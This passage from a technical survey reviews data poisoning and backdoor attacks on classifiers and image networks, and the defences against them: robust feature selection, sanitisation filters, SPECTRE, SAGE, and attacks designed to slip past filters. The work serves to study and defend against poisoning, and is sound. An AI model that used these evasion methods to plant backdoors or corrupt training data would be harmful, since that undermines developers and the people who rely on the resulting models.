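Now suppose an attacker supplies 2% of the emails. Half of these are labelled "spam" and use "offer" at a rate three standard deviations above average. The other half are labelled "legitimate" and use "winner" just as often. This raises $c_j$ for "offer" to 0.206 and lowers it for "winner" to 0.186, so LASSO selects "offer" and drops "winner". Ridge keeps both words, with weights of 0.16 and 0.15. But a defender who kept only the two largest ridge weights would make the same swap as LASSO, because any rule with a cut-off is vulnerable when features lie close to it.

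### Poisoned PDF files

Xiao and colleagues tested the three methods on detecting malware in PDF files. They collected 5,993 malicious files and 5,951 harmless ones, and used 114 features, each the number of times a particular keyword occurs in a file's internal structure. They capped every count at 20, because otherwise an attacker could gain unlimited influence over the model by repeating a keyword. Each training set had 300 files and each test set 5,000, and they averaged the results over five random draws.

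The attacker adjusted the poisoned files step by step to raise the model's loss on clean data, retraining the model after each change. Adding 75 poisoned files, which then made up 20% of the training set, raised LASSO's classification error from 2% to 20%. The errors of ridge and the elastic net rose slightly less. Adding copies of random training files with flipped labels did far less damage.

To measure the effect on feature selection, the researchers compared the top $k$ features before and after the attack. Two sets of 30 keywords out of 114 share about 8 by chance alone, so a simple count of shared keywords would be misleading. Kuncheva's stability index corrects for this:

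$$I=\frac{rd-k^2}{k(d-k)},$$

where $d$ is the total number of features and $r$ is the number that both sets contain. The index is 1 for identical sets and close to 0 for random ones. With $d=114$ and $k=30$, an overlap of 20 keywords gives 0.55, and an overlap of 8 gives 0.005.

LASSO's index fell almost to zero with less than 5% poison, or about 15 files. The elastic net's index also fell quickly, while ridge held up best. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge did better because it spreads weight more evenly over more features, so each training point affects the ranking less. They attribute LASSO's poor result, despite its reputation for robustness, to its reliance on a small set of features. This reduces the effect of random noise, but poison pushes consistently in one direction, and a model that relies on few features is easier to push.

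A low stability index does not always mean a worse model. If two keywords nearly always occur together, LASSO can replace one with the other with little loss of accuracy. The change matters more when people use the selected features as findings, for example to decide which genes to study.

### How much it helps to see the data

The attacks on PDF detectors worked about as well when the attacker had only a substitute dataset from the same source. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attacker can sometimes do worse without the actual training set. Both of the attackers it compares know the algorithm and the distribution of the honest data. The data-aware attacker chooses the poison after seeing the training set, while the data-oblivious attacker must choose it before the training set is drawn. Each attacker's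 goal is to change which features have nonzero weights in LASSO.

For any number of poisoned points, it can be proved that there are settings in which LASSO finds the right features on clean data, the data-oblivious attacker almost always fails, and the data-aware attacker almost always succeeds. The proof uses normally distributed data with many irrelevant features. By chance, a few of these features look almost relevant in any given sample, so a small amount of poisoned data is enough to make LASSO select them.

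Suppose there are 50,000 irrelevant features, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being this close to the cut-off. At least one will be close enough in 99.3% of samples, and an attacker who sees the data can find it. An attacker who picks a feature blindly has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and cannot push many features at once because the proof limits the total size of each poisoned example. With only 100 irrelevant features, even an attacker who sees the data would succeed only about 1% of the time. Reducing the number of candidate features before an algorithm uses the data therefore helps. An algorithm that picks 50 features from 50,000 still leaves the attacker 50,000 candidates to search.

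Deng and colleagues also ran the attack with partial knowledge of the data. In two medical datasets with 171 and 187 patients and thousands of genes, an attacker who saw half the patients could not identify the easiest gene to push. On images of handwritten digits, the number of poisoned points needed fell much faster as the attacker saw more of the data. The researchers attribute this to the digits being less noisy. The same reasoning may explain why substitute data worked so well in the PDF experiment, which had only 114 features. The keywords that matter would then vary much less between two samples of files than the genes that matter would between two samples of patients.

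Secrecy can protect a model when the training data are private and noisy, as with medical records that several hospitals combine under encryption, but it offers little protection when the data come from public web pages.

### Selecting features with trimmed products

Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, look for a feature selection method that works even when the attacker sees everything. They prove that one poisoned example with unlimited feature values can make LASSO choose the wrong features. Replacing the squared error with Huber's loss, or nearly any other convex loss, does not help. The attacker gives the example huge values on irrelevant features and a response that fits them perfectly, so any model that uses the right features has a very large error on that example.

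Their own method scores each feature separately.

1. For each example, multiply the feature's value by the response.
2. Discard the $n_1$ products with the largest absolute values, where $n_1$ is an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.
3. Add up the remaining products. This sum is the trimmed inner product.
4. After scoring every feature, keep the $k$ features whose sums are largest in absolute value.

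Suppose there are eight honest examples and two poisoned ones. For an irrelevant feature, the products from the honest examples are 0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.6, 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, with a sum of 0. For a relevant feature, they are 1.2, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0, with a sum of 8. If each poisoned example adds 20 to the irrelevant feature's sum and nothing to the relevant one's, the sums become 40 and 8, and choosing the feature with the larger sum selects the irrelevant one. Discarding the two largest products for each feature reduces the sums to 0 and 5.5, so the same rule selects the relevant feature.

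An attacker who knows the rule would use smaller products, such as 0.55, to avoid being trimmed. The method then discards −0.6 and one of the poisoned products, and the irrelevant feature scores 1.15, which is still far below 5.5. Any poisoned product that remains after trimming is no larger than the honest products removed, and Chen and colleagues' proof relies on this fact.

The method provably finds the right $k$ features out of $p$ as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most of order $n/(\sqrt k\log p)$, where $n$ is the number of honest examples. An exhaustive search for the set of features and examples with the smallest error can fail with about $3n/k$ poisoned examples. Like the ideal version of TRIM, this search may keep poison that fits a wrong model perfectly and discard honest points that are noisy. Ignoring constant factors, the new method is guaranteed to tolerate more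 poisoned examples than this only when $\sqrt k$ is larger than $\log p$, which for 4,000 features means more than about 70 relevant ones.

In simulations with 1,600 honest examples and 4,000 features, 10 of them relevant, the trimmed method found more of the relevant features than either LASSO or a version of LASSO with a robust loss. Once the proportion of poisoned examples passed about 4%, the other methods returned weights close to zero. Shrinking or discarding extreme feature values first did not help them much.

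Trimming each feature separately also works when the bad values are spread over the whole dataset. If 1% of the values in each of 4,000 columns are false, the average row contains 40 false values. A method that removes whole examples, as TRIM does, would then have almost no clean examples to train on.

The main weakness of Chen and colleagues' method is that it assumes honest features are independent. If "offer" usually appears in the same emails as "free", "offer" gets a high score even when it adds no information of its own. *Robust Elastic Net Regression* (Liu, 2015) instead uses trimmed products to estimate the covariance matrix and then fits an elastic net, which can account for correlations. *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* (2019) trims the gradients at every step of training. In its bound, the gradient error that poison can cause shrinks as the model improves, until only the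 noise in the responses matters. Chen and colleagues' method works in one pass, so its error depends on the size of the true weights even when the responses contain no noise.

*RobustLDS* (2026) describes a 2025 result on regression with arbitrary corruption. With $m$ examples and $d$ features, Huber regression can reach an error of order $\sqrt{d/m}+\sqrt\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and the data meet certain stability conditions. The error from poison, $\sqrt\epsilon$, does not grow with the number of features, but the ordinary sampling error, $\sqrt{d/m}$, does. The result concerns the accuracy of the weights and does not guarantee that a selector picks the right features.

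A defender can also select features several times on different parts of the data and keep those that most runs choose. Separate groups work better than overlapping random halves, which would help little because each half contains about the same share of poison as the whole. If the defender divides 5,000 examples, 20 of them poisoned, into 50 groups of 100, the poison can reach at most 20 groups, so at least 30 select features from clean data. However, groups of 100 might be too small to agree even when the data are clean. LASSO needs on the order of $k\log p$ clean examples, which is about 83 for 10 relevant features out of 4,000, ignoring constant factors.

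### Robust principal components

When many features are correlated, a defender can combine them instead of selecting a few. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The defender keeps the first few of these directions, called components, and discards the rest. For regression, the defender can project every example onto the kept components and then run a trimmed method such as TRIM. Poison in the discarded directions no longer affects the regression, but the defender has to find the components in data that the attacker may have poisoned.

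In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this problem in a system that detects attacks on computer networks. The detector measures the traffic on every link and learns the main components of a normal week's traffic. On Abilene, a US research network, four components captured most of the variation. The detector splits each new measurement into a part that these components explain and a remainder, and raises an alarm when the remainder is too large.

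The attacker in their study plans to flood a victim with traffic, and first adds junk traffic, called chaff, along the same route while the detector is learning. The filter for robust means flags a direction with unusually high variance as suspicious, but PCA includes it as an important part of normal behaviour. The chaff therefore turns the components towards the attacker's route. If they come within 20 degrees of the flood's direction, at most 34% of the flood's size shows up in the remainder.

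An attacker who knows nothing about the traffic can add chaff at random times. An attacker who can see the traffic on a single link does better by adding more chaff when that link is busy, since this raises the variance further. Because the operator retrains the detector every week, an attacker can also increase the chaff slowly over several weeks. Rubinstein and colleagues found that this could hide later attacks as well as the faster methods did, with far less chaff.

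Their defence, ANTIDOTE, looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation instead of a large variance. The median absolute deviation is the median of the values' distances from their own median. If chaff moves 10% of standard normal measurements to 10, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 3.1, but the median absolute deviation rises only from 0.67 to 0.77. ANTIDOTE finds these directions with an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID. It sets the alarm threshold with a distribution that has thicker tails than the normal one, because the remainders in real traffic had such tails.

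Small amounts of chaff compromised ordinary PCA, and moderate amounts brought it close to random guessing. After poisoning, ANTIDOTE missed far fewer attacks than ordinary PCA on nearly all routes through the network. Without poisoning, it missed attacks and raised false alarms about as often as ordinary PCA. But the chaff strategies all aimed to raise variance, so the results are less informative about an attacker who designs chaff to raise the median absolute deviation.

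### Why some datasets are hard to poison

Some datasets resist known attacks even without a defence. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examine why in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*. They ran four of the strongest known attacks on linear classifiers, adding 3 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, and recorded the most damaging result for each dataset.

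They relate the damage to three quantities, all measured along the direction of the clean model's weights. Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes. Spread is the standard deviation within the classes. The permitted range is the distance between the most extreme points the attacker may submit. The table gives some of their results for a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss.

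| Dataset | Error without attack (%) | Increase under attack (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

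Well-separated classes leave few honest points near the boundary, so a small shift of the boundary misclassifies few of them. A narrow permitted range limits the pull of each poisoned point. Suya and colleagues prove that the error under the best possible attack is at most

$$L(h_c)+\epsilon\,\ell(\text{permitted range}),$$

where $L(h_c)$ is the clean model's average loss on clean data, $\epsilon$ is the number of poisoned points per clean point, and $\ell$ gives the largest loss that a poisoned point can have within the range. Training minimises the total loss, so the poisoned model's total cannot exceed what the clean model would have on the same data. With a clean loss of 0.05, 3% poison and a largest loss of 3, the limit on the error is 14%. With a largest loss of 51 the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

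Whether removing features is worthwhile depends less on how many there are than on how much each one adds to the separation and to the attacker's permitted range. Suppose one feature adds 2 to the separation and 4 to the range, while another adds 0.1 and 20. Dropping the second reduces the separation only from 2.1 to 2 but cuts the range from 24 to 4. Dropping the first would remove nearly all the separation and still leave the attacker a range of 20.

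The evidence from real datasets is a correlation across a small number of datasets, and the exact theory covers only a simplified one-dimensional model. A stronger attack might also do more damage to the datasets that now look safe. Filtering extreme points out of the Enron data increased the ratio of separation to permitted range from 0.01 to 0.11, but the attack still raised the error by 25.6 points, compared with 31.9 without filtering. Limiting the range helped little while the two classes still overlapped so much.

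Better features can increase the separation. Many developers take a network already trained on a large dataset, use its internal representations as features, and train only a small linear model on top. Suya and colleagues tried this with photographs of trucks and ships, using features from a small network and from a deeper one at several stages of its training. As the features improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage. The correlation between each ratio and the damage was −0.98. The results were similar when the networks' own training data contained no trucks or ships.

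This experiment covered one pair of classes and a few networks. The defender also had clean photographs to set the permitted range of each feature, and networks trained on clean data. A developer who downloads a pretrained network usually cannot check its training data. If someone poisoned that data, the network may carry a backdoor into the linear model, even when all the examples used to train the linear model are clean.

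## How are suspicious training examples found and removed?

A good choice of features limits how far a poisoned example can shift a model, but it leaves the example in the training set. Sanitisation removes the example before the final training run. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the steps that most filters share.

1. Use the whole dataset, including any poison, to estimate what normal examples look like. This might mean computing the average of each class.
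2. Give every example a score for how unusual it is.
3. Choose a threshold for each class and discard the examples that exceed it.
4. Train the model on the rest.

Defenders often set the threshold so that a fixed share of each class, such as 5%, exceeds it and is discarded. If 1% of the data are poisoned, at least four fifths of the discarded examples are clean.

### Five scores

The simplest score is an example's distance to its class centre, $\|x-\mu_y\|$, where $\mu_y$ is the average of all examples with label $y$. This score gives every direction equal weight, so it can miss poison in data with many features, as the earlier example with 100 coordinates showed.

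The slab score looks only at an example's position along the line between the two class centres:

$$s(x,y)=\left|\langle \mu_{+}-\mu_{-},\; x-\mu_y\rangle\right|.$$

The class averages differ most along this line, so a point that is out of place there is more likely to mislead a classifier.

To compute the loss score, the defender trains a model on the unfiltered data and scores each example by its loss $\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)$. TRIM applies the same idea repeatedly to regression.

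The subspace score is the length of the part of a point $x$ left unexplained by the $k$ directions that account for most of the data, similar to the remainder that ANTIDOTE's detector measures. If those directions are the columns of a matrix $V$, the score is $\|x-VV^\top x\|$. Koh and colleagues choose the smallest $k$ that leaves about 5% of the data's total squared size unexplained.

The last score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, with $k=5$ in Koh and colleagues' experiments. It requires no assumptions about the overall shape of the data, but if an attacker submits six identical emails, each gets the least suspicious score, zero, because the other five are at distance zero.

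Suppose each email has two features, with all legitimate emails very close to (2, 0) and all genuine spam very close to (6, 0). The classifier $f(x)=(x_1-4)/2$ labels an email as spam when $f(x)$ is positive, and it uses the hinge loss. The table shows how the scores differ for three extra emails labelled "spam", each at distance 5 from the spam centre.

| Email | Class centre | Slab | Loss | Subspace, $k=1$ | Fifth neighbour |
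|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | 20 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| (11, 0) | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| (6, 5) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The email at (1, 0) looks like legitimate mail with the wrong label, and would push the classifier towards marking legitimate mail as spam. Its subspace score is zero because that score ignores labels, and its neighbour score is low because legitimate emails lie close by. The email at (11, 0) is an extreme case of spam that the classifier already handles correctly, but three of the five filters would probably remove it. A defender can combine several filters to catch more kinds of poison, but this also discards more honest data.

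### Voting by models trained on short time slices

Each of these scores defines what is normal using the whole dataset. *Casting out demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) instead uses many small parts of the dataset. Like ANTIDOTE, its method protects detectors of network attacks. The detectors it protects learn from recorded packets, the small units in which computers send data. If the recording contains an attack, the detector learns to treat that attack as normal.

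Most attacks appear in the traffic for only a short time. Cretu and colleagues therefore divided 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small detector, which they call a micro-model, on each. The resulting 100 micro-models then voted on every packet in the next 100 hours of traffic. A packet $P$ has the score

$$s(P)=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,L_i(P),$$

where $L_i(P)$ is 1 if micro-model $i$ classifies the packet as abnormal and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_i$ add up to $W$, and are either all equal or proportional to the number of packets in each slice. The final detector learns only from packets whose score does not exceed a threshold $V$.

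Suppose the weights are equal and $V$ is 35%. If an attack appears in 10 of the 100 slices, the other 90 micro-models can still flag it as abnormal, and the filter removes it. If it appears in 70 slices, at most 30 micro-models flag it, so it stays in the training data.

Cretu and colleagues tested the method on traffic to three servers, using two existing detectors. Sanitisation raised the share of attack packets that the first detector, Anagram, caught from 0% to 100%. Its false alarms also rose, to between 0.10% and 0.34% of packets. On the busiest server, a rate of 0.10% produced about 775 false alarms in 100 hours, compared with 99 real attack packets. The detection rate of the other detector, Payl, rose from 0% to 77% on one server, from 40% to 61% on another and from 64% to 87% on the third. The researchers used the threshold that gave the best detection, so a defender who had to choose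 one in advance might do somewhat worse.

The method also worked against polymorphic attacks, whose code changes from copy to copy. The researchers put 20 such samples in every slice and another 100 in the traffic to be filtered. The micro-models rejected all 100 because these looked different from the samples the models were trained on.

An attack that repeats the same packet for long enough defeats the vote. When the researchers placed one attack packet in every slice and in the traffic to be filtered, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. They then had the servers share models of the traffic each had rejected. If one server had learned to accept an attack but another had rejected it, the first could use the second's model to remove the attack from its own training data. Detection returned to 100% on all three servers. A more careful version, which rechecks the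 packets one by one, added no false alarms and took 11 to 33 minutes. This method requires at least one other server that the attacker has not poisoned in the same way, and a hostile server could use it to make others discard legitimate traffic.

### Reject On Negative Impact

A defender can also judge an example by its effect on the model, whether or not it looks unusual. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) proposed this for SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from word counts. In a dictionary attack, someone sends spam containing a huge number of ordinary words so that the filter learns to associate them with spam. One such attack made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when the attack emails were 1% of the training set.

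Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new email before the filter learns from it.

1. Draw 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random from the existing collection.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
3. Compare the number of mistakes the two filters make on the 50 test emails.
4. Repeat with four more random draws, and reject the new email if the average number of mistakes rises sharply.

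The small training set makes the effect easy to measure. One email is almost 5% of a set of 21, but would be 0.01% of a set of 10,000.

Nelson and colleagues tested seven versions of the dictionary attack, 15 times each, and 120 ordinary spam emails. Each attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by an average of at least 6.8, while each ordinary spam email reduced it by an average of at most 4.4. Any threshold between these numbers separates the two groups perfectly. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and a threshold chosen after seeing both groups may not work as well on new mail.

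The defence failed against focused attacks, which aim to block one particular future email. For example, a contractor might send spam full of the names of a competitor's products and staff, so that the filter marks the competitor's bid as spam. The defence misses such attacks because it measures only the harm to its 50 test emails, which is small. It also needs up to ten training runs for each new email, which is feasible for a filter that counts words but not for a network that takes hours to train.

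### Filtering what the network has learned

Distances between raw images are a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same thing, because a change of lighting alters nearly every pixel while a small sticker alters only a few. In 2018 researchers therefore began to apply filters to a network's internal representations. A neural network computes a series of lists of numbers from an image, and the last list before the output summarises what the network uses to choose a label. In ResNet-18, a common image network, this list has 512 numbers.

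The approach suits backdoor attacks. Suppose an attacker adds a sticker to photographs of cats and labels them "dog". A network trained on these data labels both real dogs and cats with stickers "dog", but it relies on different features for each group, so its representations of the two groups may differ.

Activation clustering (2018) looks for these groups directly. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects the representations of all examples in one class, and splits them into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. The defender presumes that the smaller cluster is the poison. K-means produces two clusters even when a class is clean, so the defender also needs a way to decide whether to remove either. In a comparison of defences in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) credit the method with an F1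 score of nearly 100% on backdoors in handwritten digits and small photographs. The F1 score is high only when a filter finds most of the poison and removes little else.

Spectral signatures, also from 2018, score the representations in each class as Sever scores gradients:

$$s(x)=\langle v,\; r(x)-\bar r_y\rangle^2,$$

where $r(x)$ is the example's representation, $\bar r_y$ is the class average and $v$ is the direction of greatest variance. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, judge that filters based on spectra or activations are effective against many attacks that use a fixed patch and false labels. They add that many older methods struggle when the trigger differs from image to image.

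The test fails if honest examples vary more in some other direction. Suppose the honest representations have a variance of 100 along one axis, perhaps one that reflects lighting, and 1 along another. The attacker's examples make up 5% of the class and sit 6 units out along the second axis. This raises the variance there to only about 2.7, so the filter uses the lighting axis and removes honest photographs with unusual lighting.

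SPECTRE (2021) corrects for this by whitening the data, which means rescaling them so that honest examples have a variance of about 1 in every direction:

$$\tilde r(x)=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(r(x)-\hat\mu\big).$$

In the example, whitening reduces the variance along the lighting axis to about 1, so the attacker's axis, still at 2.7, stands out. The mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ must be robust estimates, because the ordinary covariance includes the poison, and whitening with it would set the variance to exactly 1 in every direction and hide the attack. SPECTRE then ranks examples with a score that accounts for several suspicious directions. Gupta and Passerone say it removes backdoors entirely at low poisoning rates, without trusted data.

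Both methods have done much worse against newer attacks. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested them on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Each attack altered 500 photographs from one class, or 1% of the data, and left the labels correct. The table gives the percentage of test images with the trigger that the model then assigned to the attacker's class.

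| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91 | 4 | 12 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90 | 89 | 90 |
| Wicked-Blended | 94 | 94 | 56 |
| Wicked-SIG | 94 | 94 | 76 |

Both methods largely stopped Narcissus, though the models' accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95% to about 90%. The three "Wicked" attacks choose the photographs whose alteration helps the attacker most. Activation clustering had almost no effect on these attacks, and SPECTRE helped against only two. This may be partly because the altered photographs are correctly labelled. An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so its representation shares much with those of other dog photographs, and the altered photographs may not form a separate cluster.

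### What each method must be given

Filters differ in what the defender has to know before using them.

| Method | What the defender must supply |
|---|---|
| The five scores | A threshold, or a share of the data to remove |
| Voting by time slices | Data in time order, and a limit on how many slices one attack can reach |
| Reject On Negative Impact | A mostly clean collection with mostly correct labels |
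| Activation clustering | The assumption that poison is the smaller cluster in its class |
| Spectral signatures, SPECTRE | An estimate of the poisoning rate, to set how many examples to remove |
| Deep k-NN | Correct labels for nearly all the data |
| De-Pois | A trusted set, by default 20% of the data |
| SAGE | A few verified examples, both clean and poisoned |

Deep k-NN compares each example's label with the most common label among its nearest neighbours in a network's representation, and removes the example if the two differ. This suits attacks that alter images but leave their labels correct. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a dog until the network represents it like a fish. Its nearest neighbours are then fish but its label is still "dog", so Deep k-NN removes it. If the attacker can also change labels, the most common label among the neighbours becomes unreliable.

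Trusted sets avoid this dependence on the suspect data, but they take a lot of work to build. De-Pois trains a second model on trusted data to imitate a clean model, and removes examples on which the second model and the main model disagree. On CIFAR-10, its default trusted set would be 10,000 images. Han and colleagues report that its F1 score falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as the trusted share shrinks towards 0.5%, or 250 images. Other methods need 100 or 1,000 verified examples.

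The trusted set must also be clean. Han and colleagues cite earlier tests in which five such methods failed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. One of them did worse than random selection with a single poisoned image among 100. Checking images by eye is not a reliable safeguard, because in the same tests 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct.

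### SAGE: learning from verified poison

A defender who inspects data closely enough to verify clean examples will probably find some poisoned ones too. Most trusted-set methods don't use these poisoned examples, but SAGE does. In its standard setting on CIFAR-10, the defender has two verified clean images from each of the ten classes and two verified poisoned images, 22 in all.

A classifier trained on 22 images would memorise them. SAGE therefore uses a different dataset, CIFAR-100, to train only a feature extractor, a network that turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. At each step, the network receives 200 labelled reference images, two from each of 100 classes, and predicts the labels of 600 others from their similarity to the reference images. It thereby learns to produce similar lists for similar images. Training takes about half an hour on one graphics processor, and checking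 50,000 images takes four minutes.

To check an image $x$, SAGE compares it with every verified image $j$ in the set $G$:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(x,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(x,j)}}.$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for images verified as poisoned and 0 for images verified as clean. The similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The extractor learns $\tau$, which sets how strongly the closest images dominate. SAGE removes $x$ if the result is at least 0.5.

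Suppose $\tau$ is 13, close to one of the values that Han and colleagues report, and an image comes from the class that contains the poison. If its similarity is 0.8 to both poisoned images, 0.6 to the two clean images of its class and 0.1 to the other 18, it scores 0.93 and SAGE removes it. An unpoisoned image with a similarity of 0.6 to all four images from its class scores 0.497, so SAGE narrowly keeps it. But if the 20 clean images included none from this class, the unpoisoned image would score 0.99, because the poisoned images would be the only ones resembling it.

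Class balance also mattered in the experiments. SAGE removed about 200 honest images when the researchers took two clean images from each class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when they drew the clean images at random.

Han and colleagues first tested SAGE against three targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, each using 500 poisoned images with correct labels. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average, but also removed 0.6% to 1% of the clean images. The attacks then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisoned images, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

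The number of poisoned images a filter removes is better evidence of how well it works than the attack's success rate. In one CIFAR-10 test, Deep k-NN removed 19 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 10%. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell by five points, although the filter discarded only 205 of 50,000 images. Removing so few images should not have such large effects, so the defended and undefended models probably differed in some other way too.

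SAGE did less well against the four backdoors in the earlier table. The attack success rate fell to 13% for Narcissus and to 27%, 46% and 34% for the three Wicked attacks, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Only one other defence, FLARE, did better on the Wicked attacks, and it discarded so much data that accuracy fell to about 50%. Even so, a backdoor that still works 46% of the time is a serious failure for SAGE. Han and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade SAGE.

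The figure of 22 verified images also understates the work. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an inspector would have to examine about 200 random images to find two poisoned ones. An inspector who missed 86% of the poison, as the annotators did, would have to examine about 1,400. SAGE is more practical after an incident, when investigators already have a few of the attacker's files.

### Checking images that nobody has looked at

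Developers of large image models often rely on self-supervised data curation, in which existing models select the training images and people review few or none of them. Gupta and Passerone describe one such system, built for the model DINOv2. It started with a small set of good images, searched 1.2 billion web images for similar ones, and produced a training set of 142 million.

Gupta and Passerone propose a detector that checks such a collection before training begins. It passes each image through ImageBind, an existing model with 1.2 billion parameters, which turns the image into a list of numbers. An ordinary classifier, trained to separate normal images from poisoned ones, then labels the image from those numbers. They used 500 images of each kind and trained four types of classifier on 10% to 50% of them. A support vector machine trained on only 100 images classified all the remaining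 ones correctly. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same 100 classified 96.7% of the remaining images correctly. The support vector machine also performed best on two collections of face photographs that it had not trained on.

These numbers are weaker evidence about poisoning than they appear, because the experiment used an evasion attack. The researchers altered the "poisoned" photographs to fool an already trained classifier, whose accuracy on them fell to about 9%. Nobody trained a model on the altered images, so the experiment does not show that they would have harmed one or that removing them would have helped. The detector also did worse on images made with a method that looks for the smallest change that will fool a classifier, and an attacker who wants to avoid detection has good reason to keep changes small.

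A detector that makes no mistakes in a test of only 900 images could still have an error rate of about 0.3%, which would mean more than 400,000 wrong decisions in a collection of 142 million.

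## Can filtering survive an attacker who knows the filter?

The filters described so far were mostly tested against attacks that were not designed to evade them. Koh and colleagues designed attacks to evade all five filters that score examples by class centre, slab, loss, subspace and nearest neighbours. The attacker could add at most 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. The researchers ran each filter separately on the same poisoned data, discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, and trained a linear classifier on the rest. The table gives the classifier's error with whichever filter worked best.

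| Dataset | Training examples | Features | Error without attack (%) | Error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7 | Almost unchanged |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9 | 24 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9 | 29 |

The attacks did the most damage to the two text datasets. Koh and colleagues suspect that these datasets are more vulnerable because they have more features and their classes overlap more. This fits what Suya and colleagues later found about class separation.

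### Why the filters failed

The neighbour, subspace and loss filters are sensitive to small groups of points, so poisoned examples can make one another look normal. The neighbour filter accepts any group of six or more near-identical emails, and an attacker who adds 3% poison to the Enron data has about 124 to work with. A large enough group can also create one of the main directions that the subspace filter treats as normal. The loss filter is vulnerable because a model that fits one email in a group fits them all, which lowers the total training loss more than fitting a stray point does.

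An attacker can concentrate the poison at a few points without weakening the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier with two classes and a filter whose fixed limits have a simple shape, copies of two points can have the same effect as many different points. With the hinge loss, each poisoned email that the model fits badly shifts the model in proportion to the email's features. Replacing these emails with copies of their average therefore has exactly the same effect. Discarding exact duplicates does not help much, because the attacker can vary each copy slightly.

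The class-centre and slab filters are harder to fool in this way because they compare each email with the class averages, which 3% poison cannot move far. But, as in the earlier example with 100 coordinates, honest emails lie so far from their class centre that a filter which keeps them must also accept damaging poison. With 5,116 independent features of variance 1, that distance would be about 72, and poison making up 3% of a class could move its average by about 2.1 standard deviations. The slab filter restricts only one of the 5,116 directions.

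The class-centre filter was still essential, since without it the attacker could have changed the model arbitrarily. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points. The neighbour and subspace filters contributed almost nothing.

### Poison that the model fits well

Poisoned examples may not have a high loss because, as with TRIM, the loss comes from a model that has already learned from them. Suppose a spam filter learns from 500 legitimate and 500 spam emails, and 20 of the legitimate ones contain the word "invoice". An attacker adds 30 emails that read like legitimate mail and also contain "invoice", but are labelled "spam". For simplicity, the other words give all 50 of these emails a score of −1, where a positive score means spam, and training adjusts only the weight $w$ of "invoice".

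With the hinge loss and $w$ between 0 and 2, each honest invoice has a loss of $w$ and each poisoned email a loss of $2-w$. The total is

$$20w+30(2-w)=60-10w,$$

which is lowest at $w=2$. The model now classifies every invoice as spam. The poisoned emails have no loss, while the honest invoices have a loss of 2 each. If the other emails fit well, a filter that discards the worst-fitting 5% of legitimate emails removes all 20 honest invoices.

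In the Enron experiments, an attack that did not keep the poison's loss low reached an error of only 10% against the loss filter, while an improved version that kept it low reached about 24%.

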